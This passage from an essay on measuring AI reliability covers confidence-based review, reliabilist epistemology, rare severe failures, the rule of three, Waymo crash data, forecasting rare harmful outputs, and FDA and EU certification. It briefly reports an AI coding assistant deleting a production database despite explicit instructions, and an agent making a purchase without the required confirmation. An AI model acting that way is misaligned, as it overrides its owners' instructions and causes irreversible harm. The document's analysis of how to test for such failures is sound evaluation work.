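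Both agents ended well above 76 percent because Chatrath and colleagues built in a margin. They required 81 percent on the first half of the cases, then required the lower end of a confidence interval on the second half to reach 76. Across different targets, 95 percent of the thresholds they tried passed the second check with the margin, but only 46 percent passed without it. If cases were sent to review at random, either agent would need to send nearly half to reach 81 percent. Choosing cases by the agent's confidence therefore reduced the share sent to review by about 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and about 8 for GPT-5.4.

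Comparing agents at a single target can mislead, because many agents use only a few confidence levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to review. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and had a better AUC, but it needed to send 62 percent of cases to review, compared with 34 percent for MiniMax. Qwen's nearest available threshold was much stricter than the target required.

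The study's weak point is its assumption that clinicians working alone get 90 percent of cases right. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the cases an agent passes on may be harder than average, so reviewers might get fewer of them right. Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if reviewers got 68 percent right, but GPT-5.4 would need 81 percent. The assumption also limits what any agent can achieve. At a target of 85 percent, every agent had to send more than 90 percent of cases to review. With the five-point margin, this target requires 90 percent accuracy, the same as the clinicians' assumed accuracy. A hospital that wanted 95 percent would need better reviewers.

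### Durán's argument

Suppose the user has no confidence figure, or no way to check it, and knows only that the model has a good record. Whether that justifies believing a particular output is a question for the theory of knowledge. The best-developed argument that it can is *computational reliabilism*, which Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sets out for scientific algorithms in general. It has roughly these steps:

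1. People can't follow how a complicated algorithm gets from an input to its output, so they need a reason to believe the output that doesn't depend on inspecting the algorithm.
2. A person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it.
3. An algorithm is reliable if it tends to produce true outputs most of the time. The tendency covers what it would do over an appropriate range of cases, so it is more than a past record.
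4. People can recognise a reliable algorithm by *reliability indicators*, which are features of how they design, test, use and maintain it.
5. If the indicators are good enough, a person can therefore be justified in believing an output without understanding how the algorithm produced it.

Durán compares this to trusting a microscope. Its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking for, and other scientists can accept or reject what the users report. The indicators for an algorithm are similar. Some are technical, such as accuracy on a test. Others are scientific, such as whether experts helped build it and whether it uses concepts that their field accepts. The rest are social, such as debate and replication.

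A test score is therefore only one indicator among many, and Durán gives an example in which it isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. Its AUC was 0.954, which Durán describes as being right about 95 percent of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output justifies anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted body of knowledge connects these with the distance between a person's eyes.

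This example supports the fourth step but challenges the third. If the network did tend to be right about 95 percent of new people, it would be reliable by Durán's definition, however poor its science. Durán could reply that the missing science is a reason to doubt that the tendency exists outside Wu and Zhang's photographs. That seems right, but it makes the indicators evidence of reliability, while the success rate still provides the justification. Durán also doesn't say how to weigh conflicting indicators, and describes any verdict based on indicators as provisional.

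### Reliable over which cases?

The third step refers to "an appropriate range of cases", which brings back the generality problem. Buijsman argues that the range can't include everything a model might process. Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested an image classifier on vehicles in unusual positions. The classifier labelled an overturned school bus a snowplow, and it got 97 percent of the possible poses wrong. If all those poses count as appropriate cases, the classifier is unreliable and nobody is justified in believing its label, even for a bus parked at a bus stop.

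Buijsman proposes measuring reliability locally, over cases that resemble the one at hand. The answers should be similar, so for a picture labelled "hammer" we count the pictures the model labels "hammer" and those that really show one. The inputs should also be similar, differing only in plausible ways. By this standard, a gender classifier's output can justify a belief about a white man but fail to justify a similar belief about a Black woman. For the letter in the spam folder, the worker should start from the 69 percent figure rather than the 95 percent one.

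The local approach fits how people use test results, but it needs a measure of similarity and a threshold for it. If the range is too small, adding counts as a reliable way to multiply 2 by 2, and if it is too large, it includes the overturned buses again. Buijsman asks for a range that is "reasonably large, but not too large", which leaves most of the difficulty unresolved. Computational reliabilism can still accommodate local reliability. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in only one setting, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology. It succeeded in the US market, but only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark matched local doctors' best diagnoses.

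### Right for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, accepts that a good success rate can justify a belief, but argues that trusting a model requires more. The main example is a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In its training data, the X-rays of infected and healthy patients came from different collections, and those in one collection tended to show more space above the shoulders. The model learned to use that space as a cue, so even if it is usually right, its success on a given patient depends partly on how the patient happened to stand.

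Vandenburgh compares this to a legal puzzle. A bus has caused a crash, nobody saw which company it belonged to, and the Blue Bus company runs 80 percent of the buses in the city. Blaming Blue Bus in every such case would be right about 80 percent of the time, but most people think a court needs evidence about this particular crash. A model can also be right on average without using evidence about the individual case. If 2 percent of patients have a disease, a model that tells everyone they are healthy is right 98 percent of the time, but its output contains no information about any particular patient.

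The missing condition, on this view, is *safety*. A belief is safe if it is true in all the similar situations in which the person would still hold it. Researchers can partly test for safety by changing one feature of an input at a time. Alex DeGrave and colleagues combined healthy lungs with the backgrounds of infected patients' X-rays, and the COVID-19 model did worse on these images. Its diagnosis of a real patient could therefore easily have been wrong, because a healthy patient whose X-ray had the same background might have got the same result.

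Reliabilists answer that relying on the wrong feature matters only if it makes the model less reliable in practice, a reply Vandenburgh attributes to Abhishek Mishra. If every X-ray the hospital will ever take has the same framing, relying on that framing doesn't lower the model's success rate. Durán can extend this answer, because a tendency to be right covers cases that could arise as well as those that have. A model that fails when a technician moves the camera has a weaker tendency to be right than its record suggests.

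This narrows the disagreement to cases in which the shortcut would never fail in practice. A hospital can seldom know that its case is one of these, so it has good reason to run Vandenburgh's tests whichever theory is correct. The safety condition is also incomplete, because it doesn't define which situations count as similar. Vandenburgh finds that simple measures such as comparing pixels give the wrong answer. Moving a patient a few centimetres changes almost every pixel, though intuitively the change is tiny.

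### A record of past success

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, rejects the simplest form of the argument, that a scientist can believe a deep learning model purely because it has been right before. The record of deep learning as a whole can't justify that belief, because nobody knows how many failed models went unpublished. The record of a particular model is its score on test data, which Duede considers insufficient for three reasons. Models with equal scores can behave very differently in use, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their copies of ResNet-50. In many fields, unusual cases are collectively common, so even a large test will miss most kinds of them. And because nobody can read a model's reasoning from its weights, scientists can't work out in advance where it will fail.

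Duede's argument is too strong if it is about the average. If the test cases are a fresh random sample from the deployment distribution, Hoeffding's bound applies no matter how opaque the model is or how many kinds of unusual case there are. Equal scores on such a sample are also good evidence that two models will have nearly equal average performance in use. Duede's reasons apply when the test cases come from a different distribution, or when a scientist has to rely on a single output in a case unlike anything in the test. Deep learning is most valuable to science in cases unlike those in the test, because scientists don't need a model for results they already have.

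Duede thinks scientists can still be justified in relying on these models, but on other grounds that philosophers have yet to describe properly. Opacity also matters much less when someone can check the output independently. A chemist who gets a promising molecule from a model can synthesise and test it instead of relying on the model's record.

### Decisions about people

The objection in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) concerns what people do with a justified belief. The researchers, then at Google, accept reliabilism for ordinary classification. They see no reason to ask more of a program than of an expert birdwatcher, who can recognise a flycatcher without being able to explain how. They also accept that a reliable process sometimes produces false beliefs.

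Smart and colleagues argue that reliability is not enough to justify decisions with serious consequences for a person. Some US courts have used a program called COMPAS to score how likely prisoners are to commit another crime, and the score can affect how long someone stays in prison. Such scores may be accurate across a group of 10,000 prisoners without showing why a particular prisoner would reoffend. The prisoner also can't argue with the program or tell it about a change in circumstances. Smart and colleagues hold that a morally justified decision must be open to challenge and that somebody must answer for it. A high success rate provides neither, so they want human procedures around the model that provide both.

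A reliabilist can agree with all of this, because it concerns how to treat people, not what to believe about them. A defender of such scores could fairly add that parole boards also generalise from past cases and may do so less accurately, but a prisoner can at least present new facts to the board.

Appeals also catch mistakes that confidence-based review misses. The model with useful confidence was wrong on eight of the 800 cases it answered, and it was 99 percent confident about all eight. Nobody would review those eight cases unless the people affected could object.

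## Rare and severe failures

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the damage is reversible. In July 2025, an AI coding assistant from the company Replit deleted an entire production database, the live data that a business runs on, despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Rabanser and colleagues use the case to illustrate that a success rate leaves out how severe a failure is. A benchmark would count deleting the database as one failed task, the same as saving a file in the wrong format.

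*Severity* is how much harm a failure does, not how often failures occur. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, or safe but unreliable if it fails often without serious harm. For example, a lift that won't move whenever a sensor reading is doubtful may fail often, but those failures inconvenience people without injuring them.

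### Two invoice systems

Suppose a firm is choosing between two programs that pay invoices. System A makes a mistake on 5 percent of invoices, and each mistake costs $10 to put right. System B makes a $10 mistake on only 1 percent. On a further 0.01 percent, or one invoice in 10,000, it sends a large payment to the wrong account, which costs $100,000. The average costs per invoice are

A: 0.05 × $10 = $0.50

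B: 0.01 × $10 + 0.0001 × $100,000 = $10.10

B is right on 98.99 percent of invoices and A on 95 percent, but B costs 20 times as much.

The firm probably won't discover this by testing. The chance that 1,000 test invoices include at least one severe failure is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or 9.5 percent. B's measured cost per invoice will be about $0.10, a fifth of A's, if the test includes no severe failures, and about $100.10, roughly ten times the true average of $10.10, if it includes one. The measured cost is an unbiased estimate, because it averages out to $10.10 over many tests, but no single test of this size gives a figure close to that. B's cost per invoice has a standard deviation of about $1,000, so the firm would need about 3.8 million test invoices to estimate the average to within $1 with 95 percent confidence.

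### The rule of three

A test without severe failures does put a limit on how common they are. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean test becomes. To find the rate at which a clean test has only a 5 percent chance, we solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

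p ≈ 3/n

An evaluator who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. At any higher rate, the test would have shown at least one failure with more than 95 percent probability.

After B processes 1,000 invoices without a severe failure, the firm can conclude that such failures affect less than 0.3 percent of invoices. At 0.3 percent, they would cost an average of $300 per invoice, so the firm has learned very little about cost from the test.

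Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses takes 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs. This can be feasible for software, since a thousand copies of an agent could finish 3 million one-minute tasks in about two days, but evaluators then have to mark 3 million results. If an automatic marker catches only half of the severe failures, they need twice as many trials. If it wrongly flags one harmless result in 1,000, they have 3,000 false alarms to check. Running 1,000 tasks 3,000 times each would not be enough, because the rare input that triggers the failure is probably not among the 1,000.

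### A billion flight hours

In aviation, the target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that this leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, counting only one critical system of the many on each aircraft. By the rule of three, testing would have to cover 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets the target. That is more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand.

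The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made a similar argument the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. One copy of a program that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

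Engineers normally fix faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether the rate of improvement could replace some of the testing. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once they had removed 23 bugs. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

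Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in terms of what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, should conclude that

chance of running another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance that the program will run as long again without failing is therefore one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will last another million hours is 0.1 percent. Greater confidence requires other evidence, and the usual kinds are weak. If a development method has succeeded on all eight projects so far, a similar calculation gives it a 90 percent chance of succeeding on the ninth. Reliability improves when separate teams write versions of a program and the versions vote on the output, but the gain is limited because an input that is hard for one version tends to be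 hard for the others too.

These arguments are strongest for systems that work continuously, such as an autopilot that handles ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can succeed for a system that acts rarely and runs quickly. If it gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the required testing takes about 16 days. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that marks the results are trustworthy. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

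According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

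Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take the same hundred cars 400 years, because the researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles of driving. Safer cars would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this kind of estimate for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes.

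By June 2026 the driverless taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. With three events instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 7.8, so the upper limit on Waymo's rate is 0.03 such crashes per million miles, compared with a human rate of 0.21. This is strong evidence of a large improvement, and Waymo could collect it because serious injuries are much more common than deaths.

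Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its total distance is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed even if there were no deaths.

The results for individual cities show how little a perfect record can mean. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes in three places:

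| City | Driverless miles | Upper limit per million miles (3/n) | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The upper limit is far below the human rate in Los Angeles but above it in Atlanta, where average human drivers would have had about a 15 percent chance of covering the same distance without such a crash.

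The mileage also has limits that more precise statistics can't remove. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caveats that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, and critics' complaint that much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. However, an independent study described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's totals also combine successive versions of its software. If the latest version introduced a dangerous fault, earlier versions' miles wouldn't reveal it. Language models have the same problem because their developers often replace them within months.

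### The worst case and the mean of the worst cases

Investors who worry about large losses often use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average result over the worst cases. An evaluator first chooses a share, such as the costliest 1 percent, and then averages over those cases only. For System B, the costliest 1 percent of invoices consists of the 0.01 percent with severe failures and 0.99 percent with ordinary mistakes:

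CVaR = (0.0001 × $100,000 + 0.0099 × $10) / 0.01 ≈ $1,010

The *worst case* is the single highest cost. The two systems compare as follows.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 98.99% |
| Average cost | $0.50 | $10.10 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | $10 | $1,010 |
| Mean of the worst 0.01% | $10 | $100,000 |
| Worst case | $10 | $100,000 |

Both measures make B's problem obvious to someone who already knows about the wrong payments, but they don't help anyone find those payments. In a clean test of 1,000 invoices, the worst case is $10 and the mean of the worst 1 percent is about $10 for both systems.

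The worst observed score also depends on the number of runs, because more runs can lower it but never raise it. A model tested 10,000 times will tend to have a lower worst score than an equally good model tested 100 times. Evaluators can compare models fairly by giving each the same number of runs.

Zhang and colleagues compared each model's mean score with its worst score across random versions of the tasks in ComtradeBench, the trade-data benchmark whose grader they had repaired. GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight models by mean score, but its worst score was 0. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787. A firm that downloads records unattended every night might prefer the model with the higher worst score. The scores still don't measure severity, because the harm from bad trade records depends on how the firm uses them.

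### Scoring harm directly

Rabanser and colleagues measure harm separately from success. A language model reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules. On tau-bench's airline tasks, an agent must not make unauthorised changes, must charge and refund the right amounts, must verify customers' identities, and must resist customers who try to talk it out of the airline's policy. *Compliance* is the share of tasks without a violation. *Harm severity* covers only the tasks with one. The worst violation in each task counts as 0.25 if it is low in severity, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high, and the harm score is one minus the average. The researchers then combine the two:

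safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

In the February 2026 preprint, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and high-severity violations were rare.

The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score. They argue that an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent should not get a high safety score just because its catastrophes are rare. Averaging safety with consistency and robustness would hide these catastrophes further, so they propose treating safety as a hard constraint.

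This is a good reason for reporting safety separately, but their safety formula has the fault they describe. It gives that agent 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, the same score as an agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4 percent of tasks. The severity scale is too narrow for the range of real harm. In another of the researchers' examples, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it made a $31.43 purchase without the required confirmation. If a marker rated that purchase low-severity and the Replit deletion high-severity, the deletion would count as only four times as bad.

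The harm score can also get worse when an agent gets safer. If a developer eliminates an agent's minor violations but leaves the serious ones, the average severity of the remaining violations goes up. The number of high-severity violations per run, which the study also reports, is easier to interpret.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that systematic testing with their measures could have revealed the weakness behind the Replit deletion before release, but that depends on the test. They ran tau-bench 130 times, five for each of 26 tasks. If every run were free of serious violations and we treated the runs as independent, the rule of three would put the rate of such violations below 2.3 percent with about 95 percent confidence. Because the runs repeat the same tasks, they justify less confidence than that.

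A test that deliberately puts the agent in dangerous situations can find rare failures in far fewer sessions than a test of ordinary use. Suppose a coding agent deletes a database it should protect in one of every 10,000 ordinary sessions. All of these deletions happen when the database is faulty and the agent has permission to delete it. Those conditions occur in one session in 200, and the agent then deletes the database one time in 50. A test of 150 sessions with those conditions has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one deletion, whereas 150 ordinary sessions have a 1.5 percent chance. Evaluators have to think of the dangerous situation before they can test it, and they need to know how often it occurs to convert the result into a failure rate for ordinary use.

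### Does an average with the right costs solve the problem?

A defender of average scores can reply that the invoice example shows a problem with accuracy as a measure, not with averaging. Ranking the two systems by average cost, $0.50 and $10.10, gives the right order. If the scoring rule includes the true cost of every failure, the average already accounts for severity, and the earlier argument for minimising average cost applies.

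This is right in principle. For a firm that pays millions of invoices and can absorb a $100,000 loss, the average cost is what matters, and choosing by the worst case could be a mistake. If B's severe failures happened once in 10 billion invoices instead of once in 10,000, its average cost would be just over $0.10, and the firm should choose B even though its worst case would still be $100,000.

The reply is harder to use when nobody knows the costs, though approximate figures are sometimes enough. B is cheaper than A if a severe failure costs less than $4,000, because 0.0001 × $4,000 + $0.10 = $0.50, so the firm only needs to know whether the true cost is above or below $4,000. That is easy to judge for a misdirected payment and much harder for a leaked medical record or a death. Someone other than the firm may also bear the loss. If a supplier bears $99,000 of a $100,000 loss, B costs the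 firm only $0.20 per invoice, so B will look cheaper than A if the firm averages only its own costs.

Knowing the costs doesn't help if the failures are too rare to sample. To calculate B's average cost, we have to multiply $100,000 by a rate that the test can't measure. Using the correct cost and the same test results, an engineer who enters a rate of zero because no severe failure occurred gets $0.10, while one who enters the upper limit from the rule of three gets about $300.

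An average also lets ordinary gains make up for a disaster. An agent that saves $1 on each of a million tasks and once destroys a database worth $500,000 is still $500,000 ahead. Yet the owner may have forbidden the agent to delete the database, perhaps because losing it would end the business. Giving deletion an infinite penalty would make the average penalty infinite for every agent with any chance of deleting the database, so a chance of one in a hundred would score the same as one in a billion.

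A more practical rule is to set a maximum probability of severe failure, as aviation does, and pick the cheapest system that stays below it. Somebody has to choose that maximum, because an average can't determine it, and evaluators again need millions of trials without a failure to show that a system meets it. Sometimes engineers can avoid the problem by removing the system's ability to do the damage. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it by mistake, provided the permission system works.

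### Forecasting failures from near misses

An ordinary safety test records only whether a model gave a harmful answer. But a language model's answers vary from run to run, so a model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of complying if asked again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this chance, which it calls the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Two prompts may both get refusals in a test even if one has an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and the other one in a trillion.

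If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 percent. But most of the risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, so Jones and colleagues try to predict how high those probabilities get in a larger set of prompts.

Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that −log Q(n) follows a power law in n, so it shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this power law to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n. In an invented example, the riskiest 1 percent of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1 percent at least 10⁻⁴. Between these two points, −log₁₀ Q(n) falls by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast reduces it by another third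 for each further tenfold increase in n.

| Riskiest one prompt in | Elicitation probability at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ (0.0001%) | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (0.01%) | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67 (0.2%) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78 (1.7%) | Forecast |

A test with one answer to each of 1,000 such prompts would very probably find no harmful answers, but the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is forecast to produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

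The power law comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues transform the probabilities and assume that the upper end of their distribution approaches the shape called Gumbel.

The researchers tested the method with prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts for two Claude models and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts were badly wrong. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method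 that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ones. Underestimates matter most because they could lead a developer to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

These results help in deciding where to look for failures, but they don't replace millions of trials. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts in use. The simulated attackers in the misuse experiments didn't adapt to the model's answers, whereas real attackers can keep changing a prompt until it works. The forecast also uses only ten values, so another test set could give a different line, and the trend may not stay linear beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

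The elicitation probabilities are also hard to measure. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a specific harmful text or keyword, which is quick but can differ from the probability of any harmful answer. If the probability of any harmful answer is around one in a million, estimating it by repeated sampling takes millions of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces this number by sampling from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers and correcting for the steering. For example, if the steered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method estimates the risk for a given prompt, but evaluators still need a representative collection of prompts to estimate the risk in use.

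## From a score to permission to deploy

Somebody has to turn test results into a decision about whether people may use the system. This certification can be formal or informal. A regulator certifies a medical device by clearing it for sale, and an office manager certifies a spam filter by switching it on. If the main evidence is a benchmark score, the decision relies on five premises:

1. The score is a sound estimate of the system's average performance on the test distribution.
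2. The test distribution matches the deployment distribution.
3. The scoring rule captures what matters about a success or a failure.
4. The required score is high enough for this use.
5. The system people use is the one the evaluators tested, and it stays the same.

If all five premises are true, the score supports permitting the use. Each premise needs its own evidence, and much of that evidence has to come from someone other than the developer.

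| Premise | Evidence for it | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound estimate | Fresh test cases, a checked answer key, a margin of error | Whoever runs the test |
| Test matches use | A sample of real cases from the place of use | The organisation that will use the system |
| Right scoring rule | The cost of each kind of failure | People who know the work, and those a failure would harm |
| High enough score | A comparison with how people do the job now | Whoever answers for the decision |
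| Same system | Version records, repeated tests | The developer and the user together |

The required score depends on what failures cost. Suppose an agent saves a firm b dollars in staff time when it handles a refund correctly and costs it L dollars when it makes a mistake. If p is the agent's success rate, using it pays when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means

p > L / (b + L)

With a saving of $2 and a loss of $38, the agent has to be right more than 95 percent of the time. If a mistake costs $198, it has to be right more than 99 percent of the time, so a score of 97 percent would justify the first use and not the second. (The formula assumes that staff never make mistakes. If they do, the required score is lower.)

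Small doubts about the premises also add up. An engineer who is 90 percent sure of each of the five premises should be only 59 percent sure that all of them are true if the doubts are independent, and the figure could be as low as 50 percent if they aren't. If any premise is false, the score no longer shows that the system is good enough, though the system isn't necessarily dangerous.

### An eye test at the FDA

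The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 medical devices that use AI, the first in 1995. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most came to market through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on sale. The standard for acceptable performance therefore comes from an earlier product, whether or not anyone would choose that standard today. High-risk devices need their own clinical evidence. Some medical software needs no clearance, including certain programs that give doctors recommendations whose basis they can check.

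In the online edition of US federal regulations, eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* has a separate rule for software that looks for disease in photographs of the retina. Makers must report the software's *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease that it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease that it clears. A program that clears everyone can be very accurate if the disease is rare, but its sensitivity is zero.

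The rule covers much of the certification argument. Makers must give a confidence interval for every figure and justify treating several images of one patient as independent cases. They must test the software under the conditions they expect in use and measure how much its results vary with the camera and the person operating it. (D'Amour and colleagues' retina models, for example, behaved differently on an unfamiliar type of camera.) The label must describe the patients and clinics in the study so that buyers can compare them with their own.

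The rule contains no pass mark, but individual devices do have them. One example is AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in November 2022. According to Innolitics' copy of the clearance record, *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc*, the acceptance criteria were a sensitivity above 82 percent and a specificity above 87 percent. In a study of 531 people, the device achieved a sensitivity of 92.98 percent and a specificity of 91.36 percent.

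The room this leaves above the pass mark depends on how many of the 531 had the disease. If 100 did, the Wilson interval for sensitivity would run from about 86 to 97 percent. If only 40 did, it would start at about 80 percent, below the mark. The practical value of a positive result depends on who comes for screening. The next table applies the two observed figures to 1,000 people in two imaginary clinics.

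| | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease, flagged | 186 | 46 |
| People with the disease, missed | 14 | 4 |
| Healthy people flagged | 69 | 82 |
| Share of flagged people who have the disease | 73% | 36% |

The bottom row is the *positive predictive value*, which the rule also requires makers to evaluate. At 36 percent, a clinic would send almost two healthy people to a specialist for every patient with the disease. That may be acceptable for a screening test, since the main harm of a false alarm is another appointment, but it would be a poor basis for surgery. The label must therefore warn that the device only screens for disease and that patients need follow-up care.

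Another rule in the eCFR requires a test that comes closer to what a hospital wants to know. Makers of software that characterises suspicious lesions on scans must test whether it improves the performance of the people who read the scans. A program that is very accurate on its own could still fail this test if doctors ignored it when it was right and followed it when it was wrong.

Not every AI device has strong evidence behind it, even though one kind has detailed rules. RAPS (2025), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported on a study in *JAMA Network Open* which found that clinical performance studies were available at the time of clearance for 505 AI devices, or 55.9 percent. The study used public data, so the makers of some of the other devices may have had unpublished results.

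### Updates the FDA approves in advance

The FDA's system was designed for products that stay the same, but developers of AI want to retrain their models often. A significant change normally requires a new submission. Since 2022, US law has let developers include in their application a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes they intend to make and how they will assess each one. For example, the maker of a retina program might plan to retrain it on images from a new camera and promise to release the new version only if its sensitivity on a fixed test doesn't fall. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can make changes that follow it without a new submission.

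This is a sensible way to keep the system in use consistent with the tested one, but it covers only changes to the software. If a clinic starts screening younger patients, the program's performance can change even if the code stays the same. The Congressional Research Service describes an open debate about whether the FDA needs new powers to monitor devices after release, and Congress has ordered the agency to report on the question.

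Chatbots are harder to fit into this system because a product that answers any question has no single disease for which to measure sensitivity. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. In August, it announced a discussion paper on how to evaluate and monitor such devices (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) says the proposed framework would assess devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea. The framework would consider the severity of failures from the start, so a program that orders treatment would need better evidence than one that explains a leaflet.

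The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices has been a draft since January 2025. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a law firm's summary, says the draft calls for separate results for different patient groups and mentions studies of whether a device's outputs are repeatable. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency intends to finish the guidance within the 2027 fiscal year and to draft advice on generative AI.

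### "Appropriate" accuracy in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers far more than medicine. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of machinery and AI that screens job applicants. *Article 15* of the Act requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare in the instructions for use the level of accuracy and the metric they used.

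Article 15 sets no numerical threshold, and it would be hard to write one that suited both a brake sensor and a CV filter. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage in the Act, ties the expected level to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. If every product on the market is poor, a poor product can therefore match the state of the art, though it may still be unfit for its purpose.

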